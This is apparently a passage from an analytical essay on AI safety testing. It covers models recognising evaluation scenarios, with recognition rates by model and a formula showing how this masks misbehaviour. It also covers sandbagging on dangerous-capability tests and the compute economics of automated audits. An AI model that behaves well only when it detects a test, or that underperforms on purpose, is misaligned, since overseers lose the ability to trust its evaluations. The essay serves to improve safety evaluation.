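A model may behave well in a test because it has worked out that it is in one. Neo Research, a safety evaluation lab in Singapore, measured this by giving models a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, in which a fictional situation threatens their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour accordingly* reports how often each model recognised the test and changed its response:

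| Model | Developer | Score for test recognition |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

A simple calculation shows how this could mislead a tester. Let m be the share of cases in which a model misbehaves when it believes the situation is real, and r the share in which it recognises the test and behaves perfectly. The tester then observes misbehaviour at the rate:

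(1 − r) × m

If m is 10 per cent and r is 60 per cent, the tester sees misbehaviour in only 4 per cent of cases. For a second model with the same m but an r of 17 per cent, the tester would see it in 8.3 per cent. The second model would look about twice as bad, even though both behave the same way in real use. This calculation is simplified, since a model can recognise a test and still misbehave.

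DeepSeek's low score is not especially reassuring. Neo Research attributed it to weaker reasoning. V4 Pro's written reasoning identified the scenario as fictional, but the model didn't act on this consistently. A more capable successor might do so more often, and DeepSeek's test results could then improve without the model becoming any safer.

Human testers also face the problem of a model noticing that it is being tested, but automation can make it worse. An AI auditor may write emails that sound slightly wrong or invent a company whose details don't fit together, and a capable model can notice. A specialist can make the scenarios more convincing and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. CAICT describes another approach, deliberately confusing the model about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers disclose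 whether they monitor a model's full reasoning or only its final answers.

Similarly, a model may perform badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. A developer or evaluator with access to the weights can fine-tune the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. This is a good check, but it requires engineering skill and more chips.

### From a shortage of people to a shortage of chips

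Automated tests use more compute than tests by hand, partly because they run three models (an auditor, a target and a judge) where a human tester would run one. Each conversation still costs little. Suppose a conversation has 30 exchanges and grows to 20,000 tokens, and all three models cost the same as GLM-5.3 did at launch. The auditor and the target would reread the stored conversation at each turn, which would cost about 15 cents in total. New text and the models' output, including the judge's work, would add roughly another 15 cents, so 2,000 conversations would cost about $600.

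Even a very small lab could afford that, so a shortage of chips is a poor excuse for not running simple automated tests of behaviour. Long tests of dangerous abilities are much more expensive. The median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy cyber range was $168, and 2,000 runs at that price would cost $336,000. Automation also makes it easy to start another thousand runs, so labs are likely to do far more than they would by hand.

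In the earlier formula for the number of tests a lab can complete, min(L/a, C/b), chips are the limit when a test uses more chip-hours per person-week than the lab has available (b/a > C/L).

The lab in the earlier example has 192 person-weeks and 40,000 chip-hours for the year, or about 208 chip-hours per person-week. A test by hand uses 24 person-weeks and 1,000 chip-hours, or about 42 per person-week, so the lab runs out of people first. If heavy automation cut the labour to 4 person-weeks but raised the compute to 5,000 chip-hours, a test would use 1,250 chip-hours per person-week, and the lab would run out of chips first.

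| How the lab tests | Person-weeks used in a year | Chip-hours used in a year | Tests completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All by hand | 192 | 8,000 | 8 |
| All automated | 32 | 40,000 | 8 |
| Seven by hand, six automated | 192 | 37,000 | 13 |

In this example, automating every test doesn't let the lab run more of them, though it frees 160 person-weeks for other work. The lab does best with a mixture of automated and manual tests, which uses nearly all of its specialists' time and its chips. The figures are invented, and a lab with more chips per specialist could automate much more. The example also treats automated tests as equal in quality to manual ones, which is probably wrong for biological evaluations.

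Automation also changes how much a lab would gain from extra chips. With twice as many chips, the lab that tests by hand would still complete eight tests a year, but the fully automated lab would complete 16. The complaint that American chip controls hold back safety testing is therefore weak for a lab that tests mostly by hand, but it would become stronger if the lab automated long cyber and agent tests.

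ByteDance can take advantage of this more easily than most because it has promised its safety team plenty of compute. A start-up could begin with the behavioural tests, which need few people and hardly any chips, and ask an outside evaluator for help with the rest. It would still need at least one specialist to decide which tests to run and to recognise when a good score is wrong.
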